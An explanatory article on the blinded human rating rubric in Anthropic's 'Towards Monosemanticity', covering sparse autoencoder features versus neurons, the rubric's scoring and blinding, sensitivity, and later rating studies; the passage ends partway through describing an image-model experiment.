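# The blinded human interpretability rubric in "Towards Monosemanticity"

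## What was being judged, and why a person judged it

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its output by breaking the network into pieces that a person can understand one at a time. Much of the difficulty lies in choosing the pieces. In October 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*, a paper by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, argued that the usual piece, the single neuron, was a poor choice and that a different unit, which it called a feature, was a better one. Part of the evidence was a human rating. Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored a sample of neurons and features for interpretability, using a written rubric and without knowing which were which.

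### Neurons, and why they are hard to read

The model studied is a very small language model. It reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next. It has one attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, followed by one multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer of 512 units, called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. Bricken and colleagues trained the model on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text.

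The natural way to study such a layer, finding what kind of text activates each neuron, often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. One neuron in this model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Vision models have the same problem. A single neuron in the image network Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. When such a neuron activates, a researcher learns very little about what the network has detected.

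The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, so each neuron helps represent many features. This can work when features are sparse, meaning rarely present, because they then seldom interfere with each other. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network stored only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

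Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which they prevented superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, and found that neurons could still be polysemantic. They explain this with a small calculation. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and its text contains four equally common situations A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two unrelated meanings.

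### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

Bricken and colleagues therefore left the trained model as it was and looked for cleaner units afterwards, using a second small network called a sparse autoencoder. At each token, this network takes the 512 neuron activations, converts them into a much longer list of feature activations that are nearly all zero, and then tries to rebuild the original 512 numbers from that list. In symbols:

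x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here x is the list of 512 neuron activations at one token, and b is a fixed baseline of 512 numbers that the autoencoder always adds. The activation of feature i is f_i(x), which is zero when the feature is absent and larger the more strongly it is present. Each d_i is that feature's direction, a list of 512 numbers, scaled to unit length, that gives the feature's contribution to each neuron. The sum Σ runs over the full set of features, which the authors call the dictionary.

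The autoencoder computes f_i(x) much as the model computes a neuron. It subtracts the baseline from x, takes a weighted sum of what is left, adds an offset, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. Bricken and colleagues chose this rather weak method because a more powerful one might extract features that the model itself cannot use.

Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the sum of two terms. The first, called the reconstruction loss, is the squared error between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a penalty on the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. They concentrated on one called A/1, which has 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. They set aside 168 features that never activated on 100 million examples and another 292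 that activated on fewer than one in a million, which left 3,636.

Feature A/1/3450 shows what the method can find. Text in Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. The feature's direction combines many neurons, 27 of them with a coefficient of at least 0.1, and the neuron whose activity is most similar to the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. *Towards monosemanticity*, Anthropic's short summary of the paper, lists DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements among the things that other features represent. It also lists HTTP requests, which shared a neuron with Korean and academic citations.

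Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked the Arabic feature and a few others because they were easy to check. A program can recognise Arabic script from its characters, but many other features respond to things like text about fantasy games, which no simple program can recognise. The training also doesn't reward features for making sense to people. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) explains that training needs a quantity it can improve in small numerical steps, which ratings don't supply, so researchers train for sparsity and hope that interpretability comes with it. Bricken and colleagues therefore still had to check whether the typical feature was interpretable.

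### Logit weights

A unit can be described by what activates it and by how it affects the model's prediction. That effect is unusually easy to read in a one-layer model, because the MLP layer's output goes straight to the step that computes the logits. Apart from a rescaling operation called layer normalisation, that step is a matrix multiplication, so doubling a feature's activation roughly doubles its effect on every logit.

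Bricken and colleagues find the size of that push by multiplying the feature's direction d_i by the layer's output weights and then by the matrix that turns the model's internal state into token scores. This gives one number, called a logit weight, for each token in the vocabulary. A positive weight means the feature makes the token more likely. Only the differences between weights matter, so they shift the weights to make the median zero. For the Arabic feature, most weights are near zero, but a small separate group is far above it. This group consists of Arabic characters and the fragments the tokeniser uses to build them.

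These weights are a useful cross-check because the autoencoder is trained only on the activations. If a feature is active on Arabic and also raises the odds of Arabic tokens, the second fact is separate evidence for the interpretation, and the rubric gives points for it.

### The search for a number

In most of machine learning, a researcher can tell whether a method works from one easily measured quantity, such as the error on unseen data. Bricken and colleagues spent some time looking for an equivalent and did not find one that satisfied them.

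Their most ambitious candidate came from information theory. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) proposed defining features as the simplest factorisation of the activations, and measured simplicity by how much information it takes to write down both the dictionary and the feature activations. A larger dictionary takes more information to write down, but it may allow sparser activations, which take less. This worked well on synthetic data, where the researchers knew how many features there were, and dictionaries of the right size gave the best trade-offs between error and total information. On the real language model, total information did not generally correlate with how interpretable the features looked, or even with how sparse they were. Runs with hundreds of features active at once could score better than much sparser runs if their reconstruction error was low. *Interpretability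 as Compression* later reported cases where minimising description length gives more intuitive results than minimising the number of active features, but its demonstration uses MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, rather than text.

Reconstruction loss was more useful, and Bricken and colleagues kept it as one of four guides, along with the share of tokens on which features fire, toy models with known answers, and looking at the features themselves. A good dictionary needs low reconstruction loss, since the point is to explain what the layer does, but low loss cannot show that the features mean anything. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the extreme case of an autoencoder of unlimited size with exactly one feature active at a time. In theory it could rebuild every activation perfectly and still explain nothing, because it would in effect be a lookup table.

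*Towards Monosemanticity* relied on a human rater because its authors had no "metric we trust more than human judgment of interpretability". Jermyn, the rater, later defended putting human judgment first in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an essay he wrote with Chris Olah, a co-author who had given the 2023 project general research guidance. They argue that measuring a number carefully is worth little in a young field if nobody has established that the number tracks the property of interest. They give an example from their own work, in which a change to the sparse autoencoder's training looked promising on summary statistics until they inspected the features and found that the statistics were misleading. They also concede that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative work.

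Later attempts to replace the human rater have had mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues assembled eight measures, reasoning that no single ideal one exists, and found that gains on the traditional ones did not reliably improve practical performance. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from that collection and concluded that two of them should not be used at all. At some settings, an autoencoder's scores on both got worse the longer it trained. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so nobody can check a measure or a human rater against them. Bricken and colleagues faced the same problem in 2023, and used human judgment more for lack of a better option than because it had been proven accurate.

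### The 2022 rating study

Anthropic had used human raters before. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried to make neurons interpretable by design in *Softmax Linear Units*. They replaced the standard activation function in the MLP layer with SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax, a share that grows steeply with the value. Large activations then suppress small ones, so a layer with the values (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0).

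To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, "Softmax Linear Units" compared ordinary models with SoLU models at five sizes, from 1 layer to 64, taking 60 neurons from each model, or 600 in all. Another 60 came from a control model, which had the extra layer normalisation used in the SoLU models but not SoLU itself. Three of the paper's authors, Nelson Elhage, Tristan Hume and Dario Amodei, rated the neurons in random order without knowing which model each came from. They had one to two minutes per neuron to look at about 20 text snippets on which it fired strongly, each a few paragraphs long, with the firing tokens shaded in red. They marked a neuron interpretable only if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest firings.

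In models of up to 40 layers, the raters found about 35% of ordinary neurons and about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60 of each type. The control model scored roughly halfway between the other two.

Two raters rated the ordinary neurons about 40% interpretable, while the third rated them about 20%. All three rated the SoLU neurons near 60%. When they compared notes after the unblinding, the third rater seemed to have applied a stricter standard and been less willing to ignore small activations. A neuron's rating therefore depended on how much weight the rater gave to its weaker activations, but the instructions covered only the strongest ones.

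### The trouble with top examples

Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying that they had become more pessimistic about this way of measuring. Top examples show what a neuron responds to when it is strongly active. Elhage and colleagues had hoped that if those examples had one clear meaning, the neuron's weaker activations usually would too. Further experiments made that look doubtful, especially for model designs that favour strong activations with one clear meaning, as SoLU does. SoLU lets a dominant feature through and suppresses the others, so a test confined to the strongest activations covers only the part of the range that SoLU makes easier to interpret. The paper already contained a sign of this problem, in an informal and unblinded check of one neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". An author sorted about a thousand examples and found that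 many more of the weak activations were unrelated to either word after layer normalisation, which can scale suppressed activations back up, than before it.

The same thing happens in image models. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) divides a vision neuron's activations into eight equal bands and plots which kinds of image fall into each. One neuron activates most strongly on images related to snow and more weakly on images related to dogs. A person who saw only the top images would confidently call it a snow neuron.

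Top examples can also mislead because they depend on which collection of text they come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the 768 coordinates of the final output of the language model BERT, which they call neurons. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs in text from the question site Quora, historical events with dates in Wikipedia, and people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases in fiction. Two annotators looked at sets of ten top sentences, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. The figure for randomly chosen directions in BERT's output space was 82%, about the same as for neurons. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. A shared theme among top sentences is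 evidently easy to find and is weak evidence that the unit represents that theme.

To address the first of these problems, Bricken and colleagues drew examples evenly from the whole range of a unit's activation, from barely active to maximal, so that raters would also see a neuron's weaker and possibly unrelated responses. This can make good features look worse too. Arabic script accounts for 98% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active above a level of 5, but only 25% of those on which it is barely active. Sampling the whole range helps less with the problem Bolukbasi and colleagues found, because all the examples came from the Pile, although the Pile is far more varied than a collection of Quora questions.

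## How the rubric worked, item by item

Jermyn had designed the rubric himself, together with Nick Turner, another of the paper's authors. The instructions, which Bricken and colleagues print in an appendix, have six steps:

1. Form an interpretation of the unit from its positive logit weights and its activations across all intervals.
2. Rate your confidence in the interpretation, from 0 to 3.
3. Rate how consistent the high-activation tokens, which appear in bold, are with the interpretation, from 0 to 5.
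4. Rate how consistent the positive logit effects are with it, from 0 to 3.
5. If some of those effects don't fit, give 1 point if there is a gap in size between the ones that fit and the ones that don't. Otherwise give 0.
6. Rate how specific the interpretation is, from 0 to 3.

### How the points add up

The rubric score is the sum of the ratings in steps 2 to 6. The top ratings are 3, 5, 3, 1 and 3, which add up to 15, but the maximum is 14 because no unit can get the top rating on both step 4 and step 5. A unit gets 3 on step 4 only if all its positive logit effects fit the interpretation. Step 5 then doesn't apply and scores 0, so the total is 3 + 5 + 3 + 0 + 3 = 14. If a few effects don't fit but are clearly smaller than the rest, the unit can get 2 on step 4 and 1 on step 5, for a total of 3 + 5 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 14.

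Step 5 allows for stray tokens. Under superposition, a feature's direction overlaps with those of other features, so the feature also slightly raises or lowers the odds of unrelated tokens. Bricken and colleagues suspect that most of the small logit weights are interference of this kind. In the Arabic feature, a clear gap separates them from the large weights on Arabic tokens. The feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, has no such gap, and its weights shade gradually from unrelated tokens into base64 ones. Bricken and colleagues explain that a token such as "fr" occurs in base64 strings but is also an abbreviation for French, so it makes sense for the feature to raise its odds only a little. A rater who counted such tokens as inconsistent would have to deny the point to a feature that was working well.

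Step 1 earns no points, but every later step refers to it. A rater who can't form an interpretation gives the unit 0, as happened with the median neuron.

Without step 6, a rater could give full marks to an interpretation that fits everything. Even with step 6, the penalty is small. A literal-minded rater could give the interpretation "any text at all" 3 for confidence, 5 for the activations, 3 for the logit effects and 0 for specificity, for a total of 11. No sensible rater would do this, but milder versions are harder to rule out. The instructions don't specify whether a list such as "citations, dialogue, HTTP requests or Korean" counts as an interpretation. Jermyn seems not to have accepted such lists, since otherwise many neurons would have scored above 0. The instructions also don't explain the difference between a 2 and a 3 on any of the scales.

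### Scoring one interval at a time

Bricken and colleagues report scores for activation intervals of features and neurons, rather than for whole units. They divided the range between zero and each unit's maximum activation into 11 evenly spaced intervals and sampled uniformly from these, so an interval with few tokens was as likely to be chosen as one with many. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, an average of about two and a half of the 11 per unit.

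The rater first looked at the whole range and formed a hypothesis about the unit, for example that it responds to Arabic script. He then scored each interval separately by judging whether its examples fit that hypothesis.

This table shows how the rubric might apply to the Arabic feature, A/1/3450, which fires almost only on Arabic when strongly active but mostly on other text when barely active. The scores are illustrative, not Jermyn's. The last column is for an imaginary interval of the same feature in which no tokens are Arabic.

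| Step | Strong interval, 98% Arabic | Weak interval, 25% Arabic | Imaginary interval, 0% Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Confidence (0–3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3. Activations (0–5) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Logit effects (0–3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5. Gap in size (0–1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Specificity of the interpretation (0–3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 10 | 9 |

Only step 3 changes between columns, because the table assumes that the other ratings carry over from the whole feature. On this assumption, an interval with no consistent activations can still score 9. Bricken and colleagues wrote that, "very subjectively", they found features quite interpretable if they scored above 8, so such an interval would meet that threshold.

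"Towards Monosemanticity" doesn't state which steps Jermyn scored afresh for each interval. The rubric's wording suggests most scores would carry over from one interval to the next. A unit has one set of logit weights, so the scores for steps 4 and 5 can't change between its intervals unless the interpretation does. Step 6 rates the interpretation itself, which the rater forms from all the intervals together. It's less clear whether the confidence score carries over. A rater who saw mostly non-Arabic text in the weak interval might lower it from 3 to 1, and the total would fall from 10 to 8. If Jermyn rated confidence again for each interval, low scores for weak intervals would be easier to get than the table suggests.

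The percentages don't quite match what a rater would see either. They come from a program that checks characters and counts punctuation shared with other scripts as non-Arabic, even in the middle of an Arabic sentence. A person would probably accept the punctuation. Similarly, the program that checked the feature for DNA sequences looked for unbroken strings of A, T, C and G, so it rejected "TGG AGT" because of the space. Among the examples that Bricken and colleagues displayed, the feature was right in all but two of its disagreements with the program.

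A rating of 1 for the weak interval may also be harsh. Arabic makes up 25% of that interval, about 190 times its share of the training text. The feature still carries a good deal of information about Arabic, but in step 3 the rater judges whether the tokens fit the interpretation, and three out of four don't. Bricken and colleagues argue that weak activations matter less because they have less effect on the model's predictions. The interval scores don't weight activations by strength, but when Bricken and colleagues did, most of the feature's total activation fell on Arabic text.

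### Evidence used twice

Steps 3 and 4 check the interpretation against evidence the rater has already used to form it. Step 1 tells the rater to look at both the activations and the positive logit weights, so the rater can choose an interpretation that fits both. If the rater had formed an interpretation from the activations alone and only then seen the logit weights, a match would have been a successful prediction.

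It is still hard to find one interpretation that fits two unrelated lists, so a high rating on step 4 is some evidence for the interpretation. But the rubric has no equivalent of the held-out examples that later work uses. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) defines a score in which an evaluator uses an explanation to predict how a feature behaves on new text. The score is the accuracy of those predictions minus that of a baseline with no information about the feature. An explanation that fits everything would gain nothing on this score, but the literal-minded rater would give it 11 out of 14 on the rubric.

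Logit weights also only approximate a feature's effect. They could exaggerate it if the feature's activations were too small to matter, or if the feature were active only where other features had already made the same tokens very unlikely. In a check the rubric doesn't require, Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature's activation to zero and ran the rest of the model. Predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, and the only tokens the feature had been making less likely were punctuation marks shared with other scripts.

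### What the blinding covered

Jermyn didn't know whether a unit was a feature or a neuron, so he couldn't simply give features higher marks, but the examples he saw could still have hinted at which it was.

Jermyn could probably have guessed whether many units were neurons or features. The paper reports no test of this, but there are strong reasons to infer it. He was one of the paper's five core contributors and helped to draft it. He knew that neurons tended to mix several themes and that features were supposed to have one. A unit that responded only to Arabic would have looked like a feature to anyone on the project. No form of blinding could have removed this clue, because it is the property the rubric measures.

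A correct guess would not necessarily have changed the score. If every bold token in an interval is Arabic, the rater will give it a 5 whether the unit is a neuron or a feature. Bias is a greater risk with obscure units, where the score depends on how long the rater keeps looking. Bricken and colleagues mention features that made no sense to them at first but did after deeper inspection. If Jermyn expected a unit to be a neuron, he might have given up on it sooner and scored it 0, which would have unintentionally widened the gap between neurons and features.

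Bricken and colleagues could have measured the problem by asking Jermyn to guess each unit's type as he scored it. They could also have used a rater from outside the project. With only one rater, they also couldn't discover a difference in standards like the one found in the 2022 study.

### Specificity and sensitivity

The word "specific" has two meanings in the paper. In step 6 it describes the interpretation. "Arabic script" is more specific than "languages other than English", whatever the unit actually does. Elsewhere Bricken and colleagues use it for the unit's behaviour, and pair it with sensitivity:

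activation specificity = P(context present | unit active)

sensitivity = P(unit active | context present)

Specificity is the probability that a token is, for example, Arabic when the feature is active on it. For A/1/3450, this is 81% over the whole range of activation. (In medical testing, this is called positive predictive value, and "specificity" means something else.) Sensitivity is the probability that the feature is active when the token is Arabic.

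Step 3 is a rough human estimate of activation specificity. No step tests sensitivity, so the rubric can miss gaps like those in the Arabic feature, A/1/3450. In a random set of examples, this feature failed to fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another feature, A/1/3134, fired in exactly those places. When the tokeniser splits an Arabic character into two tokens, A/1/3450 fires only on the second, and a third feature fires on the first. A rater might notice a missed "al-" next to a bold token, but raters are told to judge only the bold ones. "Arabic script" would therefore get full marks, even though "Arabic script, except for some prefixes and the first halves of characters" would be more accurate. The correlation between the feature's activity and the presence of Arabic, which depends on both specificity and sensitivity, is 0.74.

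Leaving out sensitivity was reasonable given the paper's aim, because low sensitivity is a different fault from polysemanticity. Bricken and colleagues put activation specificity first for this reason. Specificity is also much easier to check, since a researcher only has to look at the text on which a unit fires. Measuring sensitivity requires finding the concept wherever it occurs, including where the unit doesn't fire.

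The rubric's two designers later tried to measure how reliably features fire on text about their concepts. In July 2024, Turner, Jermyn and Batson, in *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, had Claude rate 160,000 short passages for their relevance to concepts that Anthropic had linked to features of Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model than the one in "Towards Monosemanticity". This gave them enough passages to test three features. All three failed to fire on most text about their concept, even when it was highly relevant. The feature for brain science, for example, did not fire anywhere in a passage about the growth of nerve fibres after injury. When a feature did not fire, Turner and colleagues could often find others that seemed to cover part of the concept, much as A/1/3134 covers "al-".

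Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported the same pattern the following month and gave the example of a "flower" feature that might fire on a description of one flower but not another. In that case, either the feature doesn't match the concept or the interpretation isn't precise enough. An interpretation can hardly be much better than the examples it is based on, which include only text on which the feature fired.

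Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested sensitivity without writing an interpretation of each feature. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts that activated it and had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, write 10 new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity was the share of new texts that activated it. They applied this to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's open model Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

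The new texts might not have matched the feature they were written for. To check, Tian and colleagues showed human annotators 102 texts without revealing where each came from. The annotators judged 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. They also rated all the texts written for unrelated features as weakly related or unrelated, so they weren't just approving everything.

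Tian and colleagues found that 82 of 1,347 features (6%) were insensitive, though they describe these as "many". The true share could be higher, because they could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they began with. They excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and those that often stopped firing when the text was cut short.

Some evidence suggests that rare features do worse. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked whether the same features of the small model GPT-2 stayed active. In their smallest autoencoder, rare features, which fired on 0.5% to 5% of tokens, stayed active 65% of the time, and common features nearly always did. The rate for rare features fell to 58.5% in a larger autoencoder that also allowed more features to be active at once. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the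 higher limit on active features, because features that only just fall within the limit are easily displaced. But Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as autoencoders got larger and rose as more features were active, so the cause is unsettled. A/1 has no fixed limit on active features, so Huang and colleagues' explanation can't apply to it directly. The Arabic feature is also rarer than any in their rare group. Given how common Arabic is in the training text, it can fire on at most about 0.16% of tokens.

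### One total for several criteria

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 paper, argues that researchers use the word "monosemantic" for at least five different properties. A unit may count as monosemantic because:

- it fires on a coherent set of inputs;
- it reliably detects a particular concept;
- a short description captures its behaviour;
- it plays a single causal role in the model's computation;
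- it can't be split into smaller components.

A unit can pass by one of these standards and fail by another. According to the paper, only two conditions make a unit monosemantic. It must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria are either inconclusive evidence or properties that make a unit easier for people to understand.

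The rubric mixes these criteria. Step 3 assesses whether the inputs are coherent, while steps 2 and 6 assess whether a person can describe the unit confidently and narrowly. Steps 4 and 5 come closest to assessing causal role, but they are worth at most 3 points together. A unit with clean activations and no sensible effect on the output could score 3 + 5 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 11. A unit with perfectly sensible effects and mediocre activations could also score 11, from 3 + 2 + 3 + 0 + 3. A unit with a single causal role that the rater couldn't put into words would get 0.

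The rubric doesn't test whether a unit can be split into narrower ones, though larger dictionaries often divide one feature into several. In one of the larger dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained, more than a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. A rater could give top marks both to a feature for "the" in scientific writing and to a narrower one for "the" in physics. Whether the first is monosemantic depends on the level of detail the researcher wants, which the rubric doesn't specify.

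Because the rubric adds the item scores together, a total just above the paper's mark of 8 can include a complete failure on one item. A unit that scores 9 has lost five points and could have lost all of them on step 3. An interval that scores 12, the median for feature intervals, has lost only two points, so it can't have failed completely on any item. It must have at least 3 out of 5 for its activations and at least 1 out of 3 each for logit effects, confidence and specificity.

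## What the ratings showed, and whether other raters agreed

The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, and the median feature interval scored 12. Bricken and colleagues concluded that features were much easier to interpret than neurons, and that the typical feature was quite interpretable in absolute terms, since 12 is well above their subjective threshold of 8.

Jermyn gave a score of 0 when he could form no interpretation, but a neuron with that score can still affect the model's predictions, even if no single idea covers its inputs. For example, the neuron whose activity best matches the base64 feature's responds to base64 strings but also to code, HTML labels and parts of URLs, and it mostly raises the odds of things other than base64, such as filename endings.

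A median of 0 is also compatible with a large minority of neurons being interpretable, because the median is 0 whenever more than half of the neurons score 0. In Anthropic's 2022 study, raters found about 35% of ordinary neurons interpretable. If the other 65% had scored 0 on the later rubric, the median for all the neurons would have been 0 too. The two studies used different models and different samples of text, but their results for neurons don't conflict.

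### Which features counted

The median of 12 excludes the 460 features in A/1, 11% of the total, that fired very rarely or never. Bricken and colleagues report that, in their experience, almost none of the very rare features are interpretable. They regard these features as a by-product of training the autoencoder rather than a property of the language model.

The filter makes little difference to the comparison with neurons. If all 460 excluded features had been rated and had scored 0, the median for the whole dictionary would drop from the 50th percentile of the rated features' scores to roughly the 44th. The filter would matter much more for a dictionary with a larger share of very rare features, as at least one later dictionary had.

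### Strong and weak activations

Examples with stronger activations fitted the feature's interpretation better. Bricken and colleagues suggest this may be a sign that the features are "not quite right". Suppose the direction the autoencoder learned is tilted slightly away from the direction the model uses for a concept. Text containing the concept will still activate the feature strongly, because the two directions nearly coincide. But the learned direction also overlaps slightly with other things the model represents, so text containing those things will activate the feature weakly even when it is unrelated to the concept.

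The rating procedure could also explain part of this pattern. The strongest examples are likely to give the clearest evidence for an interpretation, so the rater probably bases it mostly on them and then judges the weak examples against it. Bricken and colleagues accept that some polysemanticity may remain in the weak activations, and they don't claim that their features are completely monosemantic.

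### How much 412 scores can show

The sample is smaller than it looks. The 412 intervals came from only 162 units, and intervals of the same unit will tend to get similar scores because they share an interpretation and logit weights. The usual correction for this is:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of scores, m is the average number per unit, and ρ is the correlation between scores of the same unit. With n = 412 and m = 2.54, the effective size is 412 if ρ is 0 and 162 if ρ is 1. Bricken and colleagues don't report ρ, but if it were 0.8, the effective size would be about 184. Since most of the rubric's items concern the whole unit, the effective size is probably nearer to 162 than to 412. That is still large enough to distinguish a median of 0 from a median of 12, but too small for fine comparisons, such as those between neighbouring activation intervals.

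Having a single rater is a more serious weakness, because a larger sample wouldn't fix it. Nobody knows how closely a second person would have agreed with Jermyn. In the 2022 study, one rater was stricter than the other two on ordinary neurons but not on SoLU neurons, which widened the gap between the two types of neuron in that rater's results.

A lenient rater would be more likely than a strict one to change the 2023 result. Someone who accepted a list of unrelated themes as an interpretation could have scored many neurons well above 0, so the median of 0 for neurons is less certain than the median of 12 for features. A second rater might well have found a smaller gap between the two, though it's hard to see how the gap would have disappeared.

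The rubric also suits this model unusually well, because the model's features act directly on the logits. In a deeper model, an early feature acts largely through later layers, so its direct effect on the logits may reveal little about its role. The 2023 scores can't show how features in such a model would be rated.

### An invitation and a replication

Bricken and colleagues answered doubts about their ratings partly by publishing the evidence. Their website displays the features of 90 dictionaries, with examples of the text that activates each feature and the tokens it promotes. They invite readers to sort the features of A/1 at random, open the corresponding neurons and do their own version of the experiment. This lets anyone check whether Jermyn's scores look reasonable, but it doesn't replace a second blinded rating, because visitors know whether they are looking at features or neurons.

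Neel Nanda, one of several outside researchers asked to comment on the paper, repeated the main part of the work. He trained a sparse autoencoder on a different one-layer model, whose neurons use the GELU activation function instead of ReLU, and reported that "a significant fraction" of the features were interpretable. He informally checked the first eight features outside the very rare group, and six seemed to make sense. With only eight features, the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%.

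Nanda's result is good evidence that the method works outside Anthropic and on another model. It is weaker evidence about the ratings, because Nanda didn't use the rubric or blinding and didn't rate neurons for comparison.

More than half of Nanda's features were very rare, firing on fewer than one token in 10,000, which is a looser definition than Anthropic's. Nearly all of these rare features detected the same direction in the neuron activations, and Nanda could not work out what it meant. If Nanda had counted them all, the median feature would have been uninterpretable. The claim that "the typical feature is interpretable" therefore depends on how many features a researcher sets aside first. Nanda wasn't sure why there were so many more rare features than in A/1, but had used a simpler method to restart inactive features during training.

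Nanda also measured how widely each feature was spread across the neurons. A single neuron accounted well for about 4% of features, and a group of two to ten neurons for another 4%. The other 92% were spread more widely, so most features do not simply reproduce a single readable neuron. Bricken and colleagues had found a clear example of this in their own model. Their autoencoder had a feature for Hebrew, but when they searched the neurons, they found none with Hebrew script among its top examples.

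### Ratings of a deeper model

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from people other than themselves for units in Pythia-70M, an open language model with six layers. Raters saw the tokens on which a unit fired most strongly, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers switched the unit off, and passages shaded to show the unit's activations. Raters then described the unit and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100.

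Some units came from a random sample. Others were the 30 with the largest estimated effect on a task, either matching a verb to its subject or predicting a person's profession from a short biography. The table gives the average ratings.

| How Marks and colleagues chose the units | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effect on subject–verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
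| Largest effect on the biography task | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Features did better in every row, which supports the 2023 result. But random features beat random neurons by only 20 points out of 100, while Jermyn's medians differed by 12 points out of 14. Part of this discrepancy may arise because partly readable neurons raise an average, while a median can stay at 0 however high the best neurons score. The 100-point scale also let raters give 20 or 30 to a unit that was only vaguely understandable.

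Marks and colleagues also use "neuron" more broadly than Bricken and colleagues, who used it only for the units of the MLP layer. For Marks and colleagues, it means any single coordinate of the model's internal vectors, including the outputs of attention and the running total that passes from layer to layer. We have less reason to expect one of those coordinates to have a meaning of its own than an MLP unit. The 32.6 from Marks and colleagues is therefore not a second measurement of the units that Jermyn scored.

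The lower two rows cover features and neurons that matter for a specific task, which the 2023 study didn't test. These features were easier to interpret than random ones, by about 10 points on one task and 29 on the other. The important neurons were about as hard to interpret as random neurons. A researcher trying to explain one behaviour would therefore gain more from using features instead of neurons than the random sample suggests, at least on tasks like these.

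The task probably affects the size of that gain. The biography features include ones for gendered pronouns and words about nursing, which are easy to name. Marks and colleagues noticed that their raters tended to describe features by topic, such as "text about politics", and to miss grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. This may have lowered the ratings of the agreement features, many of which track grammar.

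Marks and colleagues recruited their raters, whom they call crowdworkers, from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. They acknowledge that this influenced the results and that a random sample of people would probably have varied more. They report averages but no measure of how closely the raters agreed.

Human ratings have been less useful for comparing one kind of sparse autoencoder with another than for showing the large difference between neurons and features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) had several blinded raters judge whether features were interpretable by answering Yes, Maybe or No, first in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* and again in *Jumping Ahead*, which tested a design called JumpReLU. The JumpReLU study found no clear difference between the types of autoencoder. They may be equally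 interpretable, or three possible answers may be too coarse to separate them.

### Tests with hundreds of participants

Experiments on image models have used far more people, because anyone can judge whether pictures look alike. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) reports three experiments on ResNet50, a network that classifies photographs. The researchers recruited 560 people and analysed the answers of the 393 who passed their checks, each of whom completed 40 trials, giving 15,720 responses. The paper contrasts this sample with the single participant in the 2023 study.

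In each trial, the participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it. Two more images appeared between the groups, and the participant had to pick the one that belonged with the strongly activating set. This should be easier when the images in that set share a clearer visual pattern.

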